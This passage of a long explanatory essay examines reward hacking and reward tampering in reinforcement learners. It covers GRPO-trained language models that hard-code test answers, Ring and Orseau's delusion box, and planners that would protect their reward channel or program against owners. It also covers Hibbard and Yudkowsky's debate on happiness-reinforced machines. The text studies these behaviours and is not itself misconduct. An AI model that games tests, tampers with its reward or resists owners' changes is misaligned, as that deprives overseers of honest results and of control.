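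Other policy-gradient methods share GRPO's dependence on variation in reward. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a question is close to zero whenever the rewards for the model's current answers hardly vary, even if much better answers exist. The factor $p(1-p)$ is a simple example of this. The dependence affects good behaviour as well. Plyusov and colleagues show that training can make a model more accurate overall while reducing the probability of correct solutions that its samples happened to miss.

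*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is the largest test of how rare hacks spread. It covers 325 training runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems under GRPO. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check that contained a loophole. In one version, the model could write its own test function, which the weaker check would run. In another, the model could write code that just returned the expected answers to the visible examples. *SimHack* measures when hacks first made up at least half of the sampled answers.

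Some of their findings match the one-parameter example. Sampling more answers per problem could make hacking take over sooner, which they attributed to a better chance of finding and rewarding a rare hack. Repeated runs of the same training recipe also reached the halfway point at different times. In the version with visible examples, ordinary wrong programs that passed the weaker check were fairly common at first and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

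Their results also show where the example is too simple. Its starting value of $p$ fixes the odds of early discovery, but in their runs a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the halfway point. One reason is that a real network uses the same parameters for many problems, so a reward for hacking one can raise the rate of hacking on others. Another is that hacks compete with honest answers. A hack earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct program, so its advantage depended on how often the model would otherwise fail. If honest attempts always compile and succeed 90 per cent of the time, a hack earns 0.3 points more than an honest attempt on average. If they succeed 10 per cent of the time, it earns 2.7 points more. This fits the researchers' finding that starting with easy problems tended to lead to early hacking. They suggest that the hard problems are then concentrated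 late in training, when correct answers are too scarce to compete.

The update contains no record of how a reward came about. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about a grading program, where expected reward depends on the total share of answers the grader accepts, regardless of how many are correct and how many are hacks. AIXI's equation also leaves out the source of a reward, but that omission affects a forecast, whereas in policy-gradient learning it affects the change being made to the parameters.

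### Freezing the parameters and changing the reward

Freezing $\theta$ and then changing the rewards separates the two kinds of system. Suppose we freeze the ten-day learner's $\theta$ after its second success, when it tampers 97 per cent of the time, and then change the rewards so that an episode of tampering returns 0 and work still returns 10. The learner still tampers 97 per cent of the time, because rewards can affect its behaviour only by changing $\theta$.

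Suppose a planner contains a formula for reward, like the first heating controller. If its world model is frozen and the formula is replaced with one that gives tampering 0, then at its next decision it calculates 10 for work and 0 for tampering, and chooses work. AIXI has no separate formula to replace, since it infers rewards from its percepts. It would need evidence that the rewards had changed, but it would act on that evidence as soon as its forecasts shifted.

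If the learner's parameters can still be updated, it will change too, but slowly. Each update is multiplied by the return, so with no baseline, the episodes in which the learner tampers return 0 and leave its parameters unchanged. Only the rare episodes in which it works change $\theta$, each lowering it by up to 1. On average, it takes about 57 episodes for work to become more likely than tampering.

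But freezing the parameters does not always stop learning. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes language models playing ten games of Wordle in a row, with a planted loophole and a memory that carried over between games. The models often found the loophole only after several wins and losses, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. A system with such a memory can respond to changed rewards while its parameters stay fixed, so the intervention gives a clear answer only if past results do not reach the policy as observations.

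### Learners that also predict reward

Many reinforcement learners fall between REINFORCE and AIXI. They differ in whether reward only trains the policy or the system also uses predicted reward to choose actions.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, chooses like the model-free heating controller that stored an expected return for each action, except that it sometimes tries an action at random. After each episode of the ten-day example, it would move the prediction for the chosen action part of the way, say a tenth, towards the return received. Suppose both predictions start at zero. After a few dozen episodes of work, the prediction for working is close to 10. A first random attempt at tampering raises the prediction for tampering to 9, which is still below the prediction for working. A second raises it to 17.1, and from then on the learner chooses tampering because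 it predicts more reward from it.

Q-learning therefore resembles a planner when choosing an action, but with frozen parameters it can't adjust to a change in reward. The frozen table still lists 17.1 for tampering after the real return has fallen to 0, because its values come from past rewards and the agent has no world model from which to calculate new ones.

An actor-critic method learns both a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of value, called the critic. *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) describes how the critic learns by temporal differences, correcting each estimate using the next reward and the next estimate. The actor learns by gradient steps, and the critic's main use is to make those steps less noisy. Sutton and colleagues thought in 2000 that a learned value function was essential for rapid learning, since REINFORCE on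 its own was so slow.

After many episodes of work, a critic in the ten-day example would predict a reward of 10. The first successful tampering would earn 80 more than predicted, adding 8 to $\theta$ and raising $p$ from one in a million to about 0.3 per cent. An engineer could delete the critic after training without changing the actor's behaviour, whereas a Q-learner uses its predictions to choose actions and could not choose without them.

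Model-based learners can also learn to predict reward itself. The world model in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) learned from the video game *Gopher*, in which the player protects carrots from rodents, that plugging a hole or killing an enemy brings reward. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), a system called PlaNet uses its learned model to plan its actions. If the model predicts that tampering will bring reward, PlaNet can choose tampering without ever having tried it. PlaNet is therefore a planning reward maximizer with a learned forecast of reward.

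Dreamer, which extended PlaNet, uses the forecasts earlier, during training. According to *Dream to Control* (2019), it learns a reward model from past experience and trains its policy on imagined episodes. When the policy acts in the real environment, it still uses the world model to summarize what it has observed, but it does not search through possible futures before each action. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as doing the computation for planning during training.

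Imagined episodes reduce the amount of real experience a learner needs for exploration. If the ten-day learner could practise in a world model that correctly predicted the return from tampering, a million imagined episodes would give it an even chance of discovering tampering before its first real day. The resulting policy might tamper at the first opportunity, like a planner, and then continue after the reward changed, like any frozen policy.

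| System | What rewards train | What selects the action | Does selection use predicted reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | The policy | The policy | No |
| Actor-critic | The critic and the policy | The policy | No |
| Dreamer | A reward model, which helps train the policy | The policy | No |
| Q-learning | Predicted returns | The highest prediction | Yes |
| PlaNet | A reward model | Planning with the learned model | Yes |
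| AIXI | The set of surviving programs | Planning over those programs | Yes |

### What "model-free" leaves open

The last column describes what the designers built into each system, which may not be everything the trained policy does if the system is a large neural network. Williams called REINFORCE "non-model-based" because the algorithm does not learn an explicit model of how reward depends on the system's inputs and outputs. The term describes the procedure that changes the parameters. His proof requires only that the action probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, and it does not limit what a network calculates between receiving an observation and producing those probabilities.

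The single parameter $\theta$ cannot contain a world model, but a large network with a memory might. Suppose some of its connections happen to roughly predict what each action will lead to, and actions based on these predictions earn higher returns. REINFORCE will then strengthen those connections, just as it would strengthen a simple habit that earned the same returns. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes the stronger claim that a model-free algorithm may produce a network that itself carries out model-based reinforcement learning. Such a network could predict reward and choose actions accordingly, even though nobody had programmed a planner.

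The label "model-based" can also mislead, since Dreamer is trained with a model but its policy acts without explicit search. Researchers have to examine or test a network to learn whether it plans. Even a network that plans may be planning for something other than reward, like a heating controller that plans for comfort.

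## What counts as having a goal, and whether reward can be a fixed one

People who argue about the goals of machines use the word "goal" in at least three senses. The first is a represented target, which a system has if it stores a description of some outcome or quantity, estimates how well each available action would serve it, and chooses by comparing the estimates. The second is a predictive pattern, which a system has if treating it as though it pursued the goal best predicts its behaviour, regardless of how it works inside. The third is a selection target, which is whatever the process that produced the system was selecting for, such as fitness in evolution or expected return in policy-gradient learning.

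The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea of a predictive pattern, starting with *Intentional Systems* (1971). An observer can predict what an alarm clock will do from the laws of physics, or more easily by assuming that it will work as designed. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett recommended the intentional stance for more complicated things. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predicts that it will act to further its goals given those beliefs. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. His examples include a chess computer, which won't take a knight because it knows it would lose a rook, and a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

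Many philosophers balked at crediting a thermostat with wants and beliefs. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed that such talk is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That one rule covers all its feeding, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. The same is true of a thermostat, whose behaviour also follows one rule. A predator that gets food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition, because the only description that fits all the episodes is that it does what is likely to bring it food.

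Dennett also tied goals to origins. According to Bennett, Dennett held that a machine has desires only because its owners want it for something, and an animal only because evolution selected its features for something. Bennett replied that people attributed wants to animals for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. He thought the evidence that matters is how the animal behaves, and would behave, in various environments. The same reply applies to trained machines. The selection target explains how the entries in the table-based heating controller got there, but an engineer who has never seen the training records can still use those entries to predict what the controller will do.

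### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that seems to have a goal until somebody tests it. The robot moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser at any part of the scene that registers as sufficiently blue. Anyone watching would conclude that its purpose is to eliminate blue objects.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot fires through the hologram on every visit and ignores the projector. Next he fits a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does not resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Adding a side module with human-level intelligence makes no difference. The module may understand holograms, but the program that fires the laser never consults it. Alexander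 concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anybody had the goal of removing blue things, it was the robot's makers, perhaps a security agency at war with terrorists in blue uniforms.

The three senses of "goal" give different answers for this robot, a thermostat, AIXI and the ten-day learner with its parameters frozen.

| System | Represented target | Predictive pattern | Selection target |
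|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Total reward | Reward, in every situation | None, since Hutter wrote the rule directly |
| Frozen ten-day learner | None | Reward, but only while tampering still pays | Expected return during training |
| Thermostat | A set temperature, but no comparison of actions | Steady warmth, though a simple switching rule predicts as well | None from training; its makers wanted steady warmth |
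| Blue-minimizing robot | None | Less blue, until it meets a hologram or a lens | None from training; its makers wanted certain blue things destroyed |

The thermostat is a borderline case because it stores a number and compares it with the room's temperature, but does not use the number to compare actions. If an electrician connected its output to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room.

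Ordinary behaviour may not reveal whether a system has a represented target. In a comment under the essay, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the site, imagined a planning robot that behaves just like Alexander's. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, assumes that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot compares futures, so if an engineer changed its model to predict that shots would have no effect, it would have no reason to fire. An engineer could not make the same change to Alexander's robot, because it contains no such prediction.

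### Outcome devaluation, a test from animal learning

Psychologists have a similar test for animals, called outcome devaluation. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Afterwards, away from the lever, they gave the rats pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, until the rats stopped eating the pellets. Then they put the rats back with the lever but delivered no pellets.

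A rat that presses because it expects a pellet, and wants one, should now press less. To do so, it has to combine two things it learnt on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. A rat that presses from habit should carry on as before, since nothing unpleasant ever followed a press. The experimenters withheld the pellets during the test because a rat that pressed, ate and felt disgust could come to press less simply by learning a new habit. Rats with moderate training did press less. In 1982 Adams reported that the treatment reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets, but had little effect on rats that had earned 500.

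The frozen ten-day learner behaves like the heavily trained rats, since it keeps tampering after tampering stops producing reward. The thermostat and Alexander's robot would also fail the test. So would a Q-learner with a frozen table, although it compares predicted rewards and so in a sense represents a target. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a forecast of the outcome guided the choice, but failing it does not show that the system ignores reward.

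AIXI passes this test for anything it pursues only to get reward. If it has been making paper cups because its operators reward them, and it then reads convincing evidence that they no longer do, it will stop without having to make another cup. But no experience can make AIXI value reward itself any less, because evidence changes only its predictions.

### The fixed-goal argument

This suggests a short argument that reward can be a fixed goal. An agent that always ranks futures by one quantity has a fixed goal, and a planning reward maximizer always ranks them by expected reward.

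One might object that whoever controls the reward signal decides which outcomes earn reward. The owners of a car factory can reward a machine for making green cars in spring and red cars in summer, and it will switch colours to match. Its goal then seems to change with the owners' tastes. In a similar spirit, Tyler wrote in his Usenet thread *Learning What to Value* (2011) that when the part of the system that scores behaviour belongs to the environment, the agent has to work out its goal from the reward signal, as though the goal lay behind the signal.

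The Singularity Institute's car-painting AI had green cars as its absolute goal, so it would resist any switch to red. A planning reward maximizer's goal is the reward signal itself, and the colour of the cars is a means to it. Suppose such an agent earns one point per car and can paint 100 a day in either colour. It loses nothing by switching to red, so it has no reason to resist. If red paint dries more slowly and limits it to 60 cars a day, it loses 40 points a day by switching and has a reason to keep the owners from ordering red. If it can get at the counter that awards the points, it may have no reason to paint cars at all.

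The owners therefore direct the machine only while they control the reward channel. The machine has a reason to protect the channel from faults, power cuts and anyone who might turn the reward down, including the owners, but it has no reason of its own to protect what the owners wanted the channel to measure. Its goal is fixed, but it is not the goal the owners wanted it to have.

The argument also leaves open which quantity is fixed. The post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes hypothetical agents whose utility function appears on a screen and may change. One agent ranks futures by the function on the screen now. Another uses the function the screen will show at each later moment, and a third uses the one it will show at the end.

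The heating controller with a formula inside it could work in any of these ways. Suppose it can replace "one point for 20 degrees" with "a thousand points whatever the temperature". If it judges the future by its present formula, the replacement gains it nothing and would let the house go cold. If it counts the points it will receive under the new formula, the replacement is its best option. Both versions always rank futures by one quantity, but only the first has a reason to leave its formula alone. AIXI is like the second, because it counts rewards as they arrive.

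### Dewey's reward maximizers and value learners

In 2011 several researchers replaced the reward term in AIXI's formula and asked what the altered agents would do. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, compared three designs. Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and $P(h\,|\,a)$ the probability the agent gives to that history if it takes action $a$ now. A reward maximizer, an observation-utility maximizer and a value learner score the action as follows:

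$$\sum_h P(h\,|\,a)\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$$

$$\sum_h P(h\,|\,a)\,U(h)$$

$$\sum_h P(h\,|\,a)\sum_U P(U\,|\,h)\,U(h)$$

All three agents then take the action with the highest score. The first formula is AIXI's without the details of its world model. Dewey argued that an agent built this way has the goal of maximizing expected reward, which does not match human goals, so it will often work against the people who built it.

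An observation-utility maximizer has no reward signal. Its designers write a function $U$ that gives every possible history a number, and the agent tries to bring about a history with a high number. This gives the designers much more freedom, but we can infer almost nothing about an agent's behaviour from the label alone because, as Dewey pointed out, any computable agent fits the form. A thermostat fits it if $U$ is 1 for every history in which each action is the one the thermostat would have taken, and 0 for all others. The thermostat then "maximizes utility", although the function only restates its behaviour and plays no part in producing it. A claim that a machine has a utility function is informative only if the function is simpler than a list of what the machine does, or if the machine actually uses it to choose.

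A value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions and treats what it observes as evidence about which is right. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the design with a drone that delivers a sandwich to either a customer's home or workplace. The drone starts with equal credence in "deliver to home" and "deliver to work". A correct delivery is worth 1, and phoning the customer first subtracts 0.1. If the drone flies straight to either address, its expected score is 0.5. If it phones and follows the answer, its expected score is 0.9, because the formula weights the candidates by the evidence the drone will have at the end of each history. If the formula used the drone's present credences instead, a delivery to either address would be worth 0.5 even after the call. Phoning would then lower the score to 0.4, so the drone would never phone.

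Dewey's value-learning agents can learn a utility function that is unknown at first, but the designers still have to specify what counts as evidence about it. If the rule for evidence treated any answer from the customer as conclusive, however the drone had obtained it, the drone might do well by persuading the customer to choose the nearer address, which would be tampering with the evidence instead of the reward.

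### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied tampering directly in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent that can rewrite everything the agent observes. With each ordinary action, the agent also sends the box a small program. At first the program passes observations through unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any other program.

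They put four agents related to AIXI in this position, all using the same planning equations but different utility functions. Their results are mostly informal arguments, and they assumed each agent had explored enough to assign the box's existence whatever probability the argument required.

The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is its reward, a number from 0 to 1, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau calculated that it will do so at the latest when its credence that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without using the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The calculation is deliberately unfavourable to the box, because it assumes that if there is no box, the agent gets no reward for trying to use one and full reward for not trying. The ten-day machine, which would lose only a day if tampering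 failed, would try it at a credence just above 1/81.

The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations match a goal, and the value halves with every step of delay. It uses the box whenever faking the observations is sufficiently quicker than getting them honestly. If the honest route takes 20 steps and the fake one takes 10, the agent needs to give the fake route only about a one in a thousand chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it uses the box to produce monotonous observations that are easy to predict.

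The fourth agent seeks knowledge, so it tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Ring and Orseau argued that it will not use the box consistently, because doing so would stop it from learning about the world outside. Orseau later explained to Muehlhauser that an agent can fake reward but can't fake new knowledge, since it already knows any information it would feed itself. He added that the 2011 agent worked only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it might treat noise as information and watch an untuned television forever, and he thought this could fairly be called self-delusion too.

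A planner can therefore fake more than a reward signal. The goal-seeking agent has no reward channel, but it still uses the box because its utility function depends only on its observations. The reward-based agent needs to override only the reward part of its input, so it can keep observing the rest of the world, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to block their own view of it.

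That matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau compared the reward-based agent with a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program intact. In one special case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its reward to 0. An agent that fully understands its environment then gets a reward of 1 exactly when it still has its original program, so it acts just like the survival agent. They expected a learning agent to approach the same behaviour. This is a formal version of what the fixed-goal argument implies, which is that an agent that controls its reward has nothing left to do except prevent anyone from changing the arrangement.

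### Accepting a change of program

A companion paper by Orseau and Ring, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), considered agents that can rewrite their own programs in an environment that can read the programs but not alter them. Its central example is the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *simpleton gambit* describes it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, if it modifies itself so that it can only take some default action afterwards; an agent that maximizes utility accepts the offer.

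Suppose the ten-day machine gets the offer on its first morning, with a reward of 10 for each of the ten days. Accepting earns 100 in total, against 10 for working and 90 for successful tampering. If a simpleton earns nothing when the offer is false, accepting has a higher expected reward than working whenever the machine thinks the offer is more than 10 per cent likely to be true. According to LessWrong, a mistake here is dangerous because an agent that has made itself a simpleton can't recover.

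A fixed goal therefore does not guarantee that the agent will remain the kind of system that has one. The machine ranks futures by reward until it accepts the gambit. Afterwards it has no represented target, though accepting was a good choice by its earlier ranking. Orseau and Ring called agents that can end up unable to pursue their utility "mortal". Omohundro had argued that powerful AIs will usually protect their utility functions. The gambit is an exception because the environment rewards the agent for having a particular program, regardless of what the agent does with it.

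### Hibbard's utility functions over a model

Bill Hibbard, who ten years earlier had wanted human happiness to reinforce machines, proposed a remedy for the delusion box in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). Under his proposal, an agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from things in the model. The designers supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent finds whatever in its model fits. It then treats its observations as evidence about John Smith's health. The agent gains nothing by faking an observation that he is well, because it predicts that it will have faked the observation.

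In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a bit, a value that is either true or false. The bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. A sensor shows the agent the bit, but the agent can override the sensor with any value. At each step, the agent also predicts the bit's next value, and its utility is 1 if the prediction is correct. With the sensor working, the agent is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875. If it permanently overrides the sensor, it loses track of the bit and is right half the time.

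By contrast, an agent that scored itself by the sensor's reading rather than by the bit could get a perfect average score by naming any value and then making the sensor show it.

| What the named value has to match | Sensor left alone | Sensor overridden |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor's reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The bit in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's other example has three bits that cycle through seven arrangements, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that something disturbs the cycle. The agent sees two of the bits, and its utility depends on naming the third. The third bit always equals what one of the sensors showed a step earlier, so an agent with unaltered sensors can name it every time. An agent that overrides its sensors has to count through the cycle from memory, and after 69 steps the chance that nothing has disturbed the cycle is below half. Hibbard proved that the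 agent will not use the box.

The proof depends on the disturbances. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model has no particular reason to keep its sensors clear, because it can predict everything without looking. The method also needs designers who know enough about the world to write a description that will match the right thing in a model the agent has yet to learn. Hibbard thought designers could do this for the physical world, though his paper assumes a matching algorithm without supplying one. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the agent's model must be accurate, but argues that agents with bad models will have simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

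Hibbard also proved that such an agent will not rewrite its own utility function. The agent judges every alternative program by its current utility function and switches only if the alternative is strictly better. Since it already takes the best actions by that standard, no alternative can be. The proof covers any utility function calculated from the agent's history, including one based on reward. It assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, which rules out the Simpleton Gambit, so the two results do not conflict.

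Replying to Tyler about Dewey's paper in April 2011, Welch argued that designs like Dewey's are still reward maximizers. He reasoned that any machine that maximizes a value must contain hardware that calculates the value, so one can describe it as two machines, one that calculates and one that picks actions to raise the result. He thought a clever enough machine would see that it could alter the calculator. Tyler agreed that systems like Dewey's would probably wirehead unless their makers took special care, but he didn't think all of them must.

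Welch was right about the hardware, but his conclusion follows only if the machine picks actions to raise the number that the calculator will produce later. Hibbard's agent uses the calculator it has now to score the futures it predicts. A future doesn't score higher because a broken calculator shows a huge number in it, so the agent has no reason to alter its calculator, even though it could.

Building such an agent is a separate problem. Hibbard acknowledged that a real agent might make mistakes, that other agents might corrupt it, and that nobody can prove a limit on what a physical machine will do. Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed remedies for wireheading in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) and concluded that the problem was still unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines.

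### Which results apply to a policy-gradient learner

All the agents in these papers predict the consequences of their actions before choosing one. The results therefore do not apply directly to a bare policy-gradient learner, such as the ten-day learner with its single parameter, which makes no such predictions.

Ring and Orseau's threshold is a credence that the delusion box exists, which the agent holds before it uses the box. The ten-day learner has no such credence, and the box cannot affect it until it tries the box by chance. The result for the reward-based agent therefore does not predict what the learner will do when it first meets a box.

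The learner is even less likely to be equivalent to a survival agent. To acquire the habit of keeping its owners away from the reward channel, it would have to do so by chance and then collect extra reward in the same episode. It would also have to survive its failures, because if somebody deletes its parameters, it learns nothing unless a training program elsewhere records the low return and uses it to update a saved copy. Accepting the Simpleton Gambit likewise requires an agent that can foresee the payment.

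Hibbard's results don't apply to REINFORCE for a different reason. His agent keeps its sensors clear because it predicts how much worse it would do without them, and it keeps its utility function because it uses that function to compare alternative programs. REINFORCE changes the learner's parameters after each episode, whether or not the old policy would have favoured the change. The learning rule gives the learner no reason to resist a new reward.

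Dewey goes beyond his formulas when he claims in his abstract that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. This is roughly true of every method in the field if "goal" means a selection target, but if it means a represented target, the claim is true of the planners he defined and false of the ten-day learner. His conclusion that AI systems built by reinforcement learning will often work against us depends on the second meaning, at least if they do so because they foresee ways to get more reward.

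Welch complained that the formulas could not describe a practical machine, because no machine could simulate the possible futures of a complex world before every move. He expected real systems to learn which choice had worked best in similar situations, and to predict only future reward. Tyler answered that predicting reward usually requires predicting the circumstances, which is why brains contain an elaborate simulator of the world. He thought a machine could make planning practical by predicting its own future inputs at a high level of abstraction, and by grouping actions into habits so that it had to deliberate only occasionally. If capable learners come to work as Tyler expected, the results about planners could apply to them too, provided they plan for reward.

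## Hibbard and Yudkowsky on machines reinforced by human happiness, 2001 to 2008

Ten years before Welch and Tyler argued over how far a practical learner would predict the future, Hibbard proposed a machine that learns from human happiness and also forecasts it. Yudkowsky thought the machine would destroy the world. They argued about it by email in May 2003 and June 2006, and Yudkowsky returned to it in a 2008 essay. Neither gave an algorithm for the machine, so their wording is the main evidence of which kind of system each had in mind.

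### Hibbard's proposal of 2001

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) offered his plan as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He preferred to give machines good motives because he thought any set of laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer hunting for loopholes.

Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the finished recognizer into more complex machines, where it would supply the reinforcement, strengthening behaviour that led to human happiness and weakening behaviour that led to unhappiness. Hibbard called the resulting motive unconditional love for all humans.

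Hibbard saw from the start that a machine that learns from the average happiness of a group can raise the average by letting the unhappiest members die. If nine people score 8 and a tenth scores 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 when the tenth person dies. His model for the machine was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He also wanted the machine to have no values in its own interest.

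So far, the description fits the table-based heating controller during its factory training, with a happiness recognizer in place of the thermometer. The table makes no predictions, but Hibbard added that machines could learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and use the predictions as values.

In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard explained the purpose of the predictions. Reward often arrives long after the behaviour that earned it, so a learner has to work out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem. Hibbard proposed using a simulator, so that a machine could play out a family quarrel and learn in seconds from an ending that might take months in reality. He thought people do the same when they think over a game of chess. Dreamer works in a similar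 way, training its policy on imagined episodes.

Hibbard's later papers also included planning. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he pointed out that most chess programs choose moves by searching a tree of possible futures. He wrote that people plan this way too, although threats that call for a fast reaction favour learned responses. A year earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he had described how a successful plan becomes a fast, unconscious response that later plans can use as a building block. So Hibbard, who advocated reinforcement, was describing an agent that plans with a world model and also acts from habit.

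### The goal system of *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky's design, also from 2001, defined goals in terms of planning. A mind with goals has a picture of the world as it is and another of the world it wants, and it chooses actions that it predicts will lead from one to the other. He called a goal that the mind values for its own sake a supergoal, and a goal that it values only because it expects the goal to lead to something else a subgoal. For someone who plans to drive to work, opening the car door is a subgoal, and they will drop it and take the train if they find that the car keys are missing. Yudkowsky wrote that a system with enough computing power could do without subgoals and score every action by its predicted effect on the supergoals. A supergoal is a target that the mind represents, and it need not involve a reward signal.

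Yudkowsky thought that such a system could get most of the benefits of pain and pleasure from probability theory alone. He imagined an AI with a camera, a microphone and a monitor on a stormy night. The AI wants a loud noise, which has a value of 100 to it. It has noticed that flashes come before bangs, and it is 80 per cent confident that flashes cause them. If it is right, a flash produces a bang 95 per cent of the time. Flashing the monitor has a value of −1, so the expected gain from a flash is 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1, or 75.

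The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. By Bayes's rule, its confidence falls to

$$\frac{0.80\times0.05}{0.80\times0.05+0.20}\approx0.17$$

Another try is still worth about 15. After a second silence its confidence is 1 per cent, the expected gain is slightly below zero, and the AI stops. (Yudkowsky's own sums also allow for stray lightning, which changes them very little.)

The AI stopped because its belief changed, though an observer might think that two failures had punished it out of a habit. If the programmers came back and convinced the AI that lightning causes both the flash and the bang, it would stop without another try. A REINFORCE learner that lost a point for every flash would also come to flash less, but it would have no hypothesis for the programmers to correct.

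The same mechanism can make an AI very persistent. Suppose its programmers tell it that curiosity leads to a valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries, and it is 98 per cent confident that this is true. Yudkowsky calculated that it would still be 90 per cent confident after 1,694 failures in a row.

### Mannequins, May 2003

In his critique of the institute's guidelines, posted on 9 May 2003, Hibbard said that Bayesian reasoning was not enough for intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, not the other way round, and referred Hibbard to the passage with the thunderstorm. Hibbard answered that the passage describes a Bayesian mechanism for reinforcement but does not show that reinforcement emerges from reasoning. He argued that learning came first in the evolution of brains, and that reasoning evolved to solve the credit assignment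 problem.

The thunderstorm example shows that a planner can reproduce some outward effects of reinforcement, but not that every reward-shaped learner reasons. The ten-day learner, with its single parameter, clearly doesn't. Hibbard's point about evolution concerns how brains came to reason and leaves open how a finished machine chooses. In the same message, he described a finished machine with values to satisfy and a simulation model for working out how its behaviour would affect those values in the long run.

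A few days later Hibbard matched his terms to the institute's. His base values were its supergoals, and the values that a machine picks up as it learns were its subgoals. In outline, the two men were designing the same kind of system, but they disagreed over what its top-level goals should be. Hibbard wanted a definite value that a government could enforce. Yudkowsky admitted that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete, and said that a working theory would have to refer only to physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations that it knows how to perform.

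Yudkowsky then challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule. Hibbard responded on 29 May by proposing that any machine that learns and exceeds a certain speed must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. He guessed at a threshold of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Experts in human behaviour would train the recognizer. He counted a system as learning if its responses to its inputs changed over time, so the rule would apply to both planners and policy-gradient learners while they were still learning.

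Yudkowsky answered the same day. He told Hibbard that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this rule, as would a drug that kept people euphoric. He added that the AI would appear to work as long as it could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Such a calculation requires planning, so in 2003 Yudkowsky was objecting to a planner.

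Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was imagining a stimulus-response loop that satisfies immediate values. An intelligent machine would use its simulation model to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. The model would connect happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby loves its mother for her warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values grow richer as it learns about her. Hibbard loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

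Foresight is a good answer to a drug whose pleasures soon fade, but it makes matters worse if the recognizer counts mannequins as happy people. Suppose that looking after a town brings the machine 1 point of recognized happiness a day, while building mannequins takes one day and brings 10 points on every later day. A machine that plans only one day ahead will look after the town, but one that plans ten days ahead will build mannequins, because they bring 90 points instead of 10. Hibbard's world model could have predicted what a doll and a tape recording would sound like. He rejected them because he wanted his wife to be happy, and the sound was only evidence that she was.

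Hibbard's messages give conflicting evidence on whether the machine would be like him in this respect. On 16 May he wrote that happiness is a signal in the human brain and that the AI values observing this signal. A planner that values the observation has the same weakness as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which faked its own observations. On 30 May he described a machine that tries to promote people's long-term happiness, which is a goal about the people themselves. He did not work out the difference formally until his 2012 paper on model-based utility functions.

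### Two layers of learning, 2004

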